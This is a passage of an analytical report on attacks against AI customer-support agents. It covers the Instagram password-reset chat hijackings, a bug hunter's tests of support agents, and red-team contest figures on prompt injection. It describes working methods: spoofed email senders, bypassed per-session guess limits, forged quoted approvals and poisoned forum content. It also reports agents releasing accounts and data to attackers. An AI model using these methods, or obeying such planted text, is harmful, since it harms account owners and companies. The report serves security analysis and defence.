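Meta counted an account if someone had reset its password through the tool, it had no two-factor authentication (a login that requires a code or device as well as the password), and an unauthorised person had probably got in. It described its state figure as an upper bound because some of the people who reset passwords may have been the rightful owners. The tool was meant for people locked out of their accounts, and an owner who had lost an old email address would supply a new one, as a thief would, so the two cases could look much the same in Meta's records. *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, from this week in security, wrongly presented the figure as a minimum by reporting "at least 20,225" people, while SecurityWeek explained that the true number could be smaller.

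However, this bound holds only if Meta's criteria were right. Meta excluded accounts with two-factor authentication, so the total omits any such accounts that attackers took over.

Isaac and Tan (2026), in the New York Times article *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked*, reported a larger count of roughly 34,000 affected accounts, based on internal Meta documents. Attackers breached 20,000 of them and changed the usernames of more than 3,500. The most likely explanation for the other 14,000 is that attackers reset the passwords but could not log in, mostly because the owners used two-factor authentication. This is an inference from how Meta defined its smaller count, and the article doesn't explain the difference.

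It is also unclear whether all 20,225 people were Americans. ClaimDepot, a site that markets legal claims, says they were in *Meta Data Breach Impacts 20,225 U.S. Instagram Users* (2026), but offers no evidence. Maine's form asks for the total number of persons affected, "including residents", and does not limit that total to the United States.

The 20,225 affected users probably include people outside the United States. Meta reported 30 affected users in Maine and 37 in Nebraska, which together have about 3.4 million inhabitants. That is about 20 per million, and the same rate across the whole country would give fewer than 7,000 people. This estimate is rough because attackers did not choose accounts at random, and sought-after usernames may be rarer in Maine and Nebraska than in California.

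### Where the reports conflict

Meta's start date of 17 April is later than the first public trace of the method. According to Koebler, a Telegram channel that documented the attacks had posted about the vulnerability at the end of March, and later claimed that the exploit had been "quietly working for months". Isaac and Tan write that hackers discovered the bug in May, although a photo caption in the same article puts the discovery in March. The March and April dates are compatible, since a method may be described weeks before it is widely used. The claim of "months" is harder to believe because Meta announced the login service only on 19 March, unless attackers had found an earlier test version.

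Sources also disagree about the date of the repair. The CyberSec Guru, a security blog, reported an emergency fix on the evening of Friday, 29 May, two days before Meta says it discovered the problem. The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot* gives the same date but draws heavily on the blog. On Monday, 1 June, Koebler cited several Telegram channels where people said the method had stopped working within the past day, which fits Meta's date much better.

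Another reason to doubt the blog is that it quotes a Meta denial that was almost certainly about an earlier bug. The CyberSec Guru's *The Meta AI exploit* (2026) quotes a Meta spokesperson as saying that the company had fixed an issue that let an outsider request password reset emails, and that "there was no breach of our systems". SiliconANGLE (2026) had printed almost exactly the same words on 11 January, about a bug that let someone send Instagram users large numbers of unwanted reset emails, and TechRadar also carried the statement in its coverage of that incident. The statement accurately describes the January bug but not the later takeovers. The Decoder paraphrased it, and Krebs on Security (2026) repeated the blog's claim that Meta had denied any breach of its back-end database, although Meta was filing breach notices in June.

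Meta's spokesperson Andy Stone said the issue was resolved on 1 June, in a post reproduced in Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers*. More users reported losing their accounts the next day, and members of the same Telegram channels claimed that the exploit still worked, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*. Some of the users may have mistaken Meta's clean-up for an attack, because Meta was sending reset notices and requiring new checks at login. The Telegram members also had a motive to say the exploit still worked, since anyone selling a method wants buyers to think it works.

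A report from Jane Manchun Wong, an app researcher who used to work for Meta, is harder to explain away. She said she lost a second account, with a four-letter username, after the supposed fix and despite having two-factor authentication. Android Authority's *Instagram accounts continue to be hacked* relays her account along with a claim posted on Telegram that Meta had removed only the button leading to the chat and left the underlying service reachable. Attackers may have used a different method to take Wong's second account. The CyberSec Guru listed several others that were supposedly in circulation, based on posts on X and Telegram.

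The better evidence suggests that two-factor authentication generally stopped the attack, although The CyberSec Guru, The Decoder and Android Authority all reported that the attack got around it. Meta told regulators that an attacker could log in only if the owner had not enabled it, and Krebs on Security reported that the hackers who published the video also said their method failed against protected accounts. Meta had reason to play down the attack and the hackers had reason to boast about it, so their agreement counts for more than a blog's description, though it does not rule out exceptions such as Wong's.

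### Persuasion or a missing check

Most early reports said that attackers had tricked the chatbot, but Meta told the attorneys general that "the tool itself worked properly and functioned as intended". According to Meta, a separate piece of code should have rejected the request if the email address the user supplied didn't match the one on the account. A bug broke this check, so the reset link went to whatever address the user had typed. Gizmodo's *Meta Says Thousands of Instagram Accounts Were Breached* quotes a spokesperson as saying that internal checks had failed and that this "wasn't due to the AI agent itself".

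If Meta is right, the attackers needed almost no persuasion. The request in the published video is a few short, polite sentences. The writer lies about owning the account but does not invent an emergency, claim authority or apply pressure after a refusal. The tool was built to send reset links to locked-out users, and it sent them to the wrong people because the software that should have prevented this failed.

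The CyberSec Guru and The Decoder call the attack both a "confused deputy" and a prompt injection, and the first label fits better. The term "confused deputy" goes back to a 1988 paper by Norm Hardy and describes a program that has more permissions than its user and can be induced to use them on that user's behalf. The program need not be a language model, and a plain web form with the same bug would have granted the same request. In a prompt injection, an attacker's text makes a language model depart from its instructions, but here the agent was there to carry out the request.

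Schneier (2026), in *Hacking Meta's AI Chatbot*, took the opposite view. He expected Meta to block this tactic but argued that nobody can block the many others as a class, because chatbots "are not trustworthy enough for this application". Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, similarly told Krebs on Security that AI agents are as eager to help as human support staff and as easy to trick. Both may well be right about AI agents in general, but this incident is weak evidence of how easily models can be tricked if the address check was in separate code, because even a perfectly sceptical model might then have failed in the same way. The other methods that The CyberSec Guru listed would be better evidence for Schneier's view, since at least two of them supposedly depended on careful wording, but nobody seems to have confirmed them.

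Meta's explanation is convenient because the company introduced an AI customer service agent for other businesses in early June, and a faulty address check is much less embarrassing for that product than a model that can be tricked. But Meta gave the explanation in a formal letter to a state attorney general, where a false statement would be risky, and the letter promised to fix the address check, not the model. Meta's internal decisions also fit the explanation. According to documents that Isaac and Tan saw, it left all its AI support products running and paused only one experiment, called "IG Forgot Password Chat". If Meta had thought the model would hand accounts to anyone who asked, it would presumably have paused more than that.

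Even so, "worked properly" is a generous description. Meta has not published the model's instructions or said whether the model had access to the address on file. If it did, it could have caught the mismatch but didn't. The chat format may also have contributed to the bug, though this is a guess because Meta has not explained how the bug arose. An ordinary reset form usually offers to write only to addresses already on the account. In a chat, the user can type any address, so the system has to check it against the one on file.

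Human support workers do not always verify a caller's identity before making such a change. In the Princeton calls to phone companies, they moved nine numbers for callers who had not passed a single check. This is a good reason to doubt that The Next Web's claim that a human would have verified the caller holds as a general rule. The clearest change the AI agent made was to how quickly people could get support. According to The CyberSec Guru, recovering a valuable Instagram account through the older ticketing system could take weeks. The new agent answered everyone, including attackers, within seconds.

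Meta defends its agents by citing a real benefit, but its figure is weaker evidence than it sounds. Isaac and Tan report that Meta credits its automated agents with a 30% rise last year in the number of American and Canadian users who recovered hacked accounts. In its December announcement, Meta described the figure as a rise in the relative success rate of recoveries and attributed it to several changes, including better alerts and optional video selfies. The announcement also came before the new agent launched in March, so the figure can't show how many honest users that agent helped.

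### What each takeover cost

From 17 April to 31 May is 44 days, so attackers took over at most about 460 accounts a day on average. A small team could have done this without automation. The video in Koebler's article lasts 1 minute 36 seconds. If each takeover took five minutes, including changing the VPN location and logging in for the first time, the total would be about 1,700 hours of work. Five people could have done that in the time available by working about seven and a half hours a day. At half an hour per telephone call, the same number of attempts would have taken one person about five years of full-time work.

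Besides time, an attacker needed an email address and a VPN subscription, which could be reused for every later target. The location check was especially easy to defeat because one VPN setting works for every Instagram user in the same city, whereas an attacker would have to find each victim's date of birth separately.

At a hypothetical rate of $12 an hour, five minutes of an attacker's time costs $1. This estimate leaves out failed attempts and would be too low wherever Meta asked for further proof of identity. The CyberSec Guru claims that attackers got past such checks by using AI to turn victims' public photos into video selfies, which would have added some work for each account. Android Authority later reported that skilled users had moved on to scripts and Telegram bots, which would lower the cost again.

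Most of the attackers needed very little upfront effort. Someone had to find the method, and nobody knows how long that took, but once the instructions were circulating on Telegram, newcomers could start without probing the tool themselves.

### Choosing usernames from a list

Attackers mainly wanted "OG" (short for "original") usernames, which are handles of a few letters or a common word claimed in Instagram's early days. Koebler saw long text files of these usernames circulating on Telegram, each listed with the city associated with the account, so an attacker knew which location to choose for his VPN.

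These lists solved much of the selection problem that Herley described, in which attackers cannot see who is worth attacking. Unlike a bank customer's balance, a three-letter username is visible to anyone. Attackers still could not tell whether the agent would act on a particular account, most obviously because they could not see whether it had two-factor authentication. One list was posted with the message "Some of them work with the exploit, not all." Trying an account was the easiest way to find out, at around a dollar per attempt.

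The later count suggests that this was both a mass attack and the work of people with a specific target list. The CyberSec Guru had concluded from the early victims that it was targeted rather than a mass attack. But a list of desirable usernames can be very long, since there are 18,278 possible combinations of one to three letters and almost 457,000 of four.

But even if all of the roughly 3,500 changed usernames were on breached accounts, they would make up only about one in six of those accounts, a low success rate if attackers wanted only usernames. Some of the remaining accounts may have belonged to owners who had reset their own passwords. Attackers may have wanted others for their followers or private messages, or lost access before they could do anything. People may also have tried the trick on ordinary accounts because it took so little effort. Easier attacks should have that effect,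 but nobody has published a breakdown of the victims that would confirm it.

### What a stolen username is worth

According to The Next Web, thieves before 2026 got these usernames by phishing owners, breaking into their email or bribing phone company staff to carry out a SIM swap. A market in stolen handles therefore already existed, with its own brokers and channels. The Instagram attackers did not need a new way to make money from access, and this probably mattered as much as the bug.

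Reported prices for short usernames vary widely. The Next Web says they are worth thousands of dollars, while The Decoder says they can fetch six figures. The hackers behind the Telegram video claimed to have taken usernames with a combined resale value of more than half a million dollars, though Krebs on Security qualified the claim with "allegedly". The CyberSec Guru valued two stolen handles, @hey and @jowo, at more than $1 million together, but it also said that @hey alone would sell for at least five figures and perhaps six. If @hey sold for five figures, @jowo would have to be worth more than $900,000 to reach that total.

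None of these reports documents a completed sale. They give asking prices and estimates, often from people who had handles to sell, and the sellers probably received less. A buyer of a stolen username knows that the owner will complain and that Meta can take the name back. The CyberSec Guru estimates that Meta's manual review of a hijacking takes days, so the buyer may be paying for a few days of showing off or impersonating a brand. In its statement to Gizmodo, Meta said that it had restored people's access, but not whether they all got their old usernames back. The method also put many stolen handles on the market at once, which should have lowered prices.

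The attacks could have been profitable even if the usernames were worth far less than claimed. At the hypothetical $1 each, all 20,225 takeovers would have cost about $20,000. If the half-million-dollar claim were true, that one group's usernames would have covered the entire cost almost 25 times over, even if every other account was worth nothing. If the claim was exaggerated tenfold, those usernames would still have been worth about $50,000, more than twice the cost. At $6.40 each, the earlier hypothetical cost of a successful SIM swap, the same number of takeovers would have cost about $130,000, and usernames worth $50,000 would have left the attackers with a heavy loss.

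This calculation treats all the attackers as one business, although they were not. Whoever got @hey may have made a lot of money, while someone who started on 31 May with a list whose best accounts were already taken may have earned nothing. Because a few valuable accounts dominate the average, it is a poor guide to the typical attacker's income.

Some attackers had political rather than financial motives. Pro-Iranian images and messages appeared on the accounts of the Obama White House and the Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force. Meta confirms that the Obama account was hacked but disputes that the attackers used its AI support tool. Herley's profit condition does not apply to political vandals, although a lower cost makes attacks possible for people who would not have spent much on them.

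### Six weeks before anyone stopped it

According to Meta's dates, the misuse lasted just over six weeks, which is a long time for a kind of attack that is supposed to be detected quickly because it is repeated. If the Telegram post in late March described the same weakness, a warning had been public for two months when Meta shut the tool down.

Victims' complaints seem to have given Meta little warning. People who had lost their accounts told 404 Media that they had no way to reach a human about the problem. A company that replaces its support staff with an AI agent also loses the people who might have noticed by the third day that they kept hearing the same story. And 460 accounts a day is a small number that would be easy to miss on a service with billions of users, many of whom forget their passwords.

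The March announcement had described one of Meta's AI systems preventing a takeover after it detected a login from a new location, a changed password and edits to the profile. In the Instagram attacks, the VPN disguised the new location, and a changed password is normal after a password reset.

The method stopped working soon after it became widely known. Krebs on Security reports that it spread across several Telegram channels on 31 May, the same day Meta says it discovered the misuse and disabled the tool. By then, defaced accounts had made the problem publicly obvious. People who wanted to sell usernames had good reason to keep the method quiet, but they could not stop others from using it on a former president's account.

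The evidence for the prediction of quick discovery is therefore mixed, and daily figures would help to settle it. If a few people took a handful of accounts each day until late May and many more people took the rest in the final weekend, the attack was caught soon after it grew. A steady 460 a day would mean that a mass attack went undetected for six weeks. The Telegram channel's remark that people had begun abusing a method that had long worked "quietly" suggests the first pattern, but Meta has released only the total.

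### The missing success rate

No one has published figures for the attackers' income, the number of attackers, or how many stolen usernames were sold. The largest gap is the number of attempts, because Meta counted only accounts on which somebody reset the password, not chats in which the agent refused.

If the 34,000 accounts in the internal documents are the ones that had a reset, then attackers (and some honest owners) got into about 59% of them. This rate only covers cases where the agent had already done what they asked, so it mostly measures how many accounts lacked two-factor authentication. It is not comparable to the 78% from the Princeton calls, which is a share of all calls made.

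The number of chats would also help settle the argument about the cause. If the 34,000 resets came from 40,000 chats, the agent rarely refused, as one would expect if nothing was checking the address. If they came from two million chats, the agent refused more than 98% of the time and the attackers succeeded by trying repeatedly.

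## A bug bounty researcher's tests of AI support agents

Nobody outside the group that found the Instagram method knows how much work it took. Bug bounty hunters, who look for weaknesses in companies' systems and report them for a reward, are a better source on that kind of work because they often publish what they did.

Inti De Ceukelaire, a Belgian bug bounty hunter, earned over $50,000 by testing AI support agents for a few weekends. He used no automated scanners, which test websites for known faults, and most of his methods needed only emails, chats or phone calls. He presented the work at the hacker conference DEF CON 34 in 2026. *Hacking AI customer service agents* (Ayoub and De Ceukelaire, 2026) describes it for Intigriti, a company that runs bug bounty programmes for other businesses and has De Ceukelaire as a founding member.

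### What the tests found

Several agents misidentified the sender of an email. An email names its sender in more than one place, and in some cases the mail system verified one while the agent relied on another. An attacker could then pass the company's check as himself while the agent treated him as a customer. If the agent could read out billing statements or edit a profile, the attacker could ask it to do so, and sometimes he could also receive the reply.

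Other agents counted failed attempts badly. One would not change an account's phone number until the customer entered a code sent to the email address on file, and it stopped accepting guesses after a few failures. But it counted failures separately for each way of typing the address, so an attacker could get three more guesses by writing the same address differently. If the chat limit worked, an attacker could call the company's automated phone line, where each call started a fresh count. In one case, the testers took over an account by trying possible last four digits of a Social Security number until one worked.

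Some support systems number their cases in sequence and give each case its own email address. An attacker can email a hundred consecutive addresses at once, reach any open cases among them, and try to make the agent disclose what those cases contain.

The agents also accepted forged context. In one example, an attacker's email includes a fake quotation of an earlier reply in which the company approves a refund. The support staff's screen displays the quotation as a colleague's message, and the agent treats it as approval to pay $4,200. The company has a placeholder name, and Ayoub and De Ceukelaire do not say whether any money was paid. In a related method, staff and the agent see different text in the same email, so a person may approve something different from what the agent then does.

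Ayoub and De Ceukelaire conclude that human oversight alone does not make these systems safe. Their examples support this for a reviewer who sees only what the attacker has arranged, but a reviewer who checked the company's own records would not have found the $4,200 approval.

### What a refusal teaches

Probing means testing a support channel to learn what it checks, allows and refuses. Most probes fail, but a failed probe can still be worth making. When the agent refused to change a phone number without a code, the tester learned that it could change phone numbers, that it required a code, and where the code went. By entering a few wrong codes, the tester then learned that guesses were limited and what the limit was.

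Knowing a company's rules makes deception more effective. Nakash, Kour and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents*, built a team of AI attackers to target a simulated customer-service desk. Persuasion based on the desk's policy worked better than emotional manipulation, coercion or standard jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model ignore its restrictions. An outsider rarely has the internal policy, but can reconstruct parts of it from the agent's refusals.

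A refusal hurts an attacker even less when the attacker has an honest request to fall back on. In one task from *TACT-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents under attack, a simulated customer returns a Bluetooth speaker and tries to get the refund as store credit emailed to a different address. She changes tactics after each refusal, and if every tactic fails, she accepts the refund on the gift card already on file. She is then no worse off for having tried, and the company has a record of a completed return.

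A consistent agent makes each refusal more informative. Suppose an attacker thinks a new cover story has an even chance of being any good. A bad story never works, and a good one works in a fraction q of attempts. After n refusals in a row, the chance that the story is good is

(1 − q)^n / (1 + (1 − q)^n)

Suppose a good story persuades 30% of human support workers but works in 90% of chats with an AI agent, and an attacker starts with a story that has a 50% chance of being good. One refusal from the agent lowers that chance to 9%, and the attacker can try another story. One refusal from a person lowers it only to 41%, because the attacker may have reached the wrong worker, and it takes seven refusals from people to bring it below 10%. At the earlier hypothetical prices of $5 a call and 10 cents a chat, getting below 10% costs $35 by phone and 10 cents by chat.

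Most of this saving comes from the low price of a chat rather than the agent's consistency. If a good story worked in only 30% of chats, the attacker would need seven chats too, but together they would cost just 70 cents. A company that made its agent less predictable would therefore remove only a small part of the saving.

AI support agents are available at all hours, even on a Sunday night, which helps people who hack in their spare time. De Ceukelaire told De Cremer (2017), in *Hello from the other side. Interview with a bug bounty hunter*, that he had a day job at a radio station and hacked for a few hours a week at most. He generally tried every idea he had, and only a few worked. That is a sensible way to work when testing an idea takes a few minutes.

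### The cost of finding a target

Once a method works, the attacker needs accounts or cases to use it on. Enumeration means running through many names, addresses or case numbers to learn which are real or open to attack. If each guess costs c and a fraction h of guesses hits a real target, the average cost of a hit is

c / h

The numbering system largely determines h. Suppose a company has 10,000 open cases and each guess costs a hundredth of a cent. If the company numbers its cases in sequence and one in five recent cases is still open, a hit costs a twentieth of a cent on average. If it assigns random 12-digit numbers instead, only one guess in 100 million hits an open case, and the average cost of a hit rises to $10,000.

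In 2024, a 15-year-old bounty hunter called Daniel exploited the sequential ticket numbers in Zendesk, a helpdesk system popular with large companies. He had to find the support ticket that contained one particular message, so he opened his own ticket at about the same time to learn roughly what its number would be. In his published example, this left only nine numbers to try.

Attackers can also enumerate companies. *Pwn the Enterprise*, a newsletter post about attacks on business AI tools, reports finding more than 3,500 agents on the open internet that companies had built with Microsoft's Copilot Studio. Some of these agents may be hard to fool or control nothing valuable. But in Herley's terms, enumeration raises the density of viable targets before the attacker starts the part of the attack that takes more effort.

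### Limits per session and limits per account

How much a limit on attempts costs an attacker depends on what the company counts. The four Social Security digits are a convenient example because they have only 10,000 possible combinations and do not change. Suppose the company allows three guesses and a session costs the attacker 10 cents.

If the limit applies to each session, the attacker opens a new session after every third guess. He can try all 10,000 possibilities in 3,334 sessions. On average, he finds the right one after about 1,667 sessions, which cost $167. He is certain to get into any account he chooses if nobody notices the traffic.

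If the limit applies to the account across every channel, he gets three guesses in total and a 0.03% chance of success. The table compares the limits, including for an account that could net the attacker $10,000 after monetisation.

| | Three guesses per session | Three guesses per account |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of getting into a chosen account | 100% | 0.03% |
| Average profit from attacking a $10,000 account | $9,833 | $2.90 |
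| Average cost per successful takeover | $167 | $333 |

The limit per account protects any particular customer very well, but it only doubles the average cost of a takeover. The attacker can no longer choose his victim, but he can still make three guesses on each of thousands of accounts and will get into one in every 3,333. If an ordinary account leaves him $60, as in the earlier example, neither attack is profitable at these prices, but both would be if sessions became ten times cheaper.

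In 2019, Instagram limited how many password-reset codes someone could guess from one internet address, but did not stop them from using many addresses to guess the code for the same account. Laxman Muthiyah, a security researcher, described the flaw on his blog, The Zero Hack. The codes had six digits and were valid for ten minutes, and Instagram allowed about 200 guesses from each address. Muthiyah sent 200,000 guesses from 1,000 machines. He estimated that trying all one million codes would take 5,000 addresses and cost about $150. Facebook, as Meta was then called, fixed the flaw and paid him $30,000.

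Sophos' *Instagram bug could have allowed anyone to take over your account* (2019) advised programmers to protect the account under attack as well as slow down each attacker. The current NIST standard protects the account by requiring providers to disable an authenticator, such as a code generator, after at most 100 consecutive failures on that account. Against a six-digit code, 100 guesses have a one in 10,000 chance of success. NIST applies the same limit to recovery codes. A lower limit would force more honest customers into account recovery and make it easier to lock somebody out on purpose.

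By this standard, the three extra guesses that De Ceukelaire obtained in the chat were almost useless on their own. They matter if the attacker can repeat the trick indefinitely. Issuing a new code for each attempt only doubles the average number of guesses he needs, because he can no longer rule out codes he has already tried. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire therefore overstate the protection when they write that this makes the trick futile. A firm limit on guesses per account protects the customer much better.

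Even a firm limit on guesses per account leaves a gap, which Muthiyah found about a month later. Paganini (2019), in *White hat hacker demonstrated how to hack a million Instagram accounts*, explains that one device could request reset codes for many users, and that Instagram checked each guess against all the codes issued to that device. With codes outstanding for 100,000 users, one guess had about a 10% chance of matching one of them. No account needed to receive more than one wrong guess. Facebook paid $10,000 for the discovery.

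### What $50,000 in bounties measures

*Quantitatively Differentiating System Security* (Schechter, 2002) proposed measuring a system's security by its "cost to break", the lowest expected cost for anyone to find and exploit a weakness in it. Schechter argued that a bounty puts an upper bound on this cost, since a criminal could have bought the same discovery at the same price. A lower bound is harder to establish because the company has to offer a reward for every weakness and repair each one until the reports stop.

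Bounties are therefore some evidence of an attacker's fixed cost, but the bound applies to single discoveries, and Ayoub and De Ceukelaire give only a total. The $50,000 would average $5,000 across ten bounties but only $1,000 across fifty. *Pwn the Enterprise* reports the bounty for one finding, $8,000 for hijacking a customer-service agent built with Copilot Studio.

An attacker who bought a method for $8,000 and made the earlier hypothetical profit of $1.70 per chat would need about 4,700 chats to recover the money. Schechter suggested that a system that costs $1,000 to break might be strong enough to protect $100, but noted in a footnote that this assumes the attacker cannot spread the cost over ten or more thefts. An attacker probably can spread the cost that way against an AI support agent that treats every customer alike.

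The work probably cost much less than the bounties. If "a few weekends" means four, at 16 hours each, De Ceukelaire earned about $780 an hour. A beginner would probably earn less. De Ceukelaire had been finding flaws in helpdesks since at least 2017, and he told De Cremer that he had worked on one target for over two years before reaching the really interesting bugs. A fair estimate of the fixed cost would include some of the time he spent gaining that experience, as well as the weekends when he found nothing.

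Bounties also depend on what a company is willing to pay. Zendesk rejected Daniel's report at first and never paid him for it, while companies that used Zendesk paid him more than $50,000 in total for the same flaw. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire note that most security teams would see little urgency in fixing a chatbot that can be made to email its transcript to a stranger, although a criminal could use the feature for phishing. A low bounty can mean that the flaw was easy to find, that the company thought it harmless, or that the company paid poorly.

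None of this measures how much a criminal would earn. A company that wants the information pays the bounty hunter, so he doesn't need money mules or buyers for stolen accounts, and nobody reverses the payment. A thief who made the same discovery would have to turn it into money himself. He might earn far more, because a company pays a bounty once and a thief can keep stealing until somebody stops him. He might also earn nothing, if the accounts contain nothing he can sell.

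The $50,000 is also weak evidence of how common these faults are. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire do not say how many companies De Ceukelaire tested or how many tests failed. Intigriti has a commercial reason to make the work look quick and lucrative, and the article ends by inviting readers to try its more than 70 public bounty programmes. The payments suggest that the faults were real, since companies have little reason to pay for reports they cannot confirm. But the total could be this high because weak agents are common, or because an expert knew how to find a few careless companies.

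### Old flaws in new systems

Many of these weaknesses are ordinary web and email flaws, and several are older than AI support agents. In 2017 De Ceukelaire found one he called Ticket Trick. As SecurityWeek's *Internal Communications of Many Firms Exposed by Helpdesk Flaws* explains, some helpdesks let outsiders read messages sent to a company's support address. He could use that address to sign up for the company's internal chat, read the confirmation link on the helpdesk and join the chat. He earned more than $20,000 from the trick.

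Daniel's attack on Zendesk seven years later had the same aim and also involved no AI agent. NIST's *CVE-2024-49193 Detail* (2024), the official record of the flaw, lists three causes: poor detection of faked senders, access for anyone copied into an email, and predictable ticket addresses. All three reappear in De Ceukelaire's tests of AI agents. The 2019 Instagram flaw was likewise a limit that was not tied to the account. In October 2025, KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reported that criminals were exploiting a similar fault, missing authentication in Zendesk, to flood people's inboxes with threatening messages from hundreds of companies at once.

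The vulnerability in the automated phone lines De Ceukelaire tested does not depend on a language model. A simple menu that keeps no record of the previous call would have the same fault.

The objection is weaker for forged context. People have always faked approvals, but text hidden from staff helps an attacker only if software reads it and can act on it. Another of De Ceukelaire's methods depends on software in the same way. An attacker posts a comment on a company's public forum, and the comment enters the agent's document library. The agent can then offer customers an invented discount code and cite the company's own website as the source.

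An AI support agent can also make an old flaw more valuable to attackers. On Zendesk in 2024, Daniel could read a ticket by faking a sender, but he needed several more steps to get into a company's internal chat. If an agent can issue refunds or change account details, an attacker who fakes a sender in the same way may get the money or the account directly. The flaw is no easier to find, but exploiting it takes less work, and the attacker does not have to wait for an employee to open the message.

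The bounties do not show that AI support agents are easier to exploit than older helpdesks. Daniel earned about as much from a system without an AI agent as De Ceukelaire did from his weekends testing them. A fairer comparison would involve sending the same requests to the same agent many times and counting how often it complied.

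## Red-team tests of repeated and automated manipulation

Red-teaming means attacking a system, with permission, to find out where it fails. Unlike Meta's filings and De Ceukelaire's bounties, red-team experiments count failed attempts as well as successful ones, so they can show how many attempts an attacker needs. Some also replace the human attacker with a language model, which lets researchers estimate what an attack costs without human labour.

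In a direct attack, the attacker chats with the agent, for example to ask a support agent to change the email address on someone else's account. In an indirect attack, usually called indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or document that the agent reads while working for somebody else. Most of the newest figures are for indirect attacks, so they are only loosely relevant to support chats.

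### A contest with 1.8 million attempts

Gray Swan, an AI security company, held a public red-teaming contest from 8 March to 6 April 2025, sponsored by the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 people attacked agents built on 22 language models in 44 simulated jobs. They made about 1.8 million attempts, and over 62,000 succeeded, or about one in 29. The prize pool was $171,800, or about 10 cents per attempt and $2.77 per success.

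In one of the jobs, the agent was a medical clerk with access to 100 patients' records. It was instructed never to look up anyone except the current user, and the contestant had to make it reveal another patient's record. As with the invented bank in *τ-Knowledge*, the rule existed only in the model's instructions, and the lookup tool accepted any patient number the model supplied.

The organisers also measured success per session, which was 5.7% for direct attacks, 27.1% for indirect attacks and 12.7% overall. The overall rate is higher than one in 29, presumably because a session could contain several attempts. Direct attacks obtained confidential information in 7.8% of sessions and a forbidden action in 4.2%, so a contestant needed about 13 sessions on average for a leak and 24 for an action. For comparison, an attacker paying 10 cents per chat in the earlier invented example broke even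 at a success rate of 0.17%.

### Reusing attacks that work

The one-in-29 rate counts both attempts to find a working method and attempts to reuse one. After the contest, the researchers selected 4,700 of the best attacks and ran them on 19 models, including some that contestants had never seen. With a single query, the attacks broke the rules in 20% to 60% of the jobs, depending on the model. With ten queries, they did so in nearly all the jobs on most models. These attacks had already worked at least once, so the results describe an attacker who has paid the fixed cost of finding a method and now pays only for further attempts.

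Attacks that beat the more robust models tended to work on weaker ones too, and models from the same developer shared many weaknesses. One attack template, reused with only the request changed, worked in 58% of the jobs on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. An attacker who has paid to beat a strong model therefore probably has an attack that also works on cheaper ones.

Attacks are less likely to transfer from free models to closed commercial ones than the other way round. In a later Gray Swan contest, participants found 95 attacks that worked on Alibaba's Qwen model but on none of the closed commercial models. An attacker can practise cheaply on a free model, but some of what they learn won't work on other models.

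### How far agents have improved

The later contest covered only indirect attacks. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made 271,588 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. The success rate, about one in 31, was almost the same as in 2025, although in most scenarios an attack now counted only if the agent's final reply also gave no hint that anything was wrong. The rate ranged from 0.5% (about one in 200 attempts) for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% (about one in 12) for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

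The number of successful attacks on each model rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, so contestants did not seem to run out of attacks that worked. But they could switch scenarios whenever they liked, and a few skilled people accounted for a large share of the successes.

Gray Swan has since turned attacks from its contests into a benchmark of 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published in September with the model Claude Fable 5.1, gives the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in a given number of attempts. For Fable 5.1, the chance was 0.1% after one attempt and 1.0% after 15. The best model from another developer reached 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most were between 24% and 53%. Fable 5.1 failed mostly when it operated a computer through its screen. When it worked through software tools, as support agents do, the rate after 15 attempts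 was 0.0%.

Results for 100 or more attempts are harder to find. VentureBeat reports figures from Anthropic's February 2026 tests of Claude Opus 4.6, which went up to 200 attempts. When the model operated a screen without extra safeguards, 17.8% of first attempts succeeded, and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed.

| Indirect attacks on | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | Most attempts tested |
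|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, using a screen | 17.8% | not given | 78.6% after 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, coding | 0% | 0% | 0% after 200 |
| Claude Fable 5, all settings | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% after 15 |
| Claude Opus 5, all settings | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% after 15 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, all settings | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% after 15 |

The Opus 4.6 rows come from a different test than the other three, so the table does not show a single trend. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a set of third-party notes on an Anthropic system card, gives a more direct comparison with 2025. On 19 scenarios from the benchmark built after the 2025 contest, attackers beat Claude Mythos Preview 0.1% of the time with one attempt and almost never even with 100 attempts. The 2025 models had broken their rules after one attempt in 20% to 60% of the full set of 44 jobs.

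The best recent figure for direct attacks comes from OpenAI, which trained a model called GPT-Red to attack its other models. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in August 2026, as did 3.77% of indirect attacks. The Hacker News (2026) describes one class of direct attack that imitates the model's own reasoning. It succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. Contestants had already used a very similar attack in 2025.

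The best models have clearly become much harder to attack, but the benchmark results probably overstate how much, because a real attacker can design new attacks for the model they are targeting. The benchmark replays 1,804 old attacks, none of which were tailored to Fable 5.1. Anthropic notes that models do worse on the benchmark if contestants attacked them directly, so it excludes those models from the comparison.

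Tailoring an attack can make it much more likely to succeed. When OpenAI ran GPT-Red against GPT-5.1 in a copy of the contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. Criminals do not have GPT-Red, and training something like it would be a large fixed cost. But the result suggests that some attacks in the human contest failed because of the contestants' limits rather than the agents' strength.

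The gap between developers' models also matters more to an attacker than the best model's record, because the attacker can choose which company to approach. A company that runs its support desk on a cheaper or older model gets that model's weaknesses.

### Why an average success rate misleads

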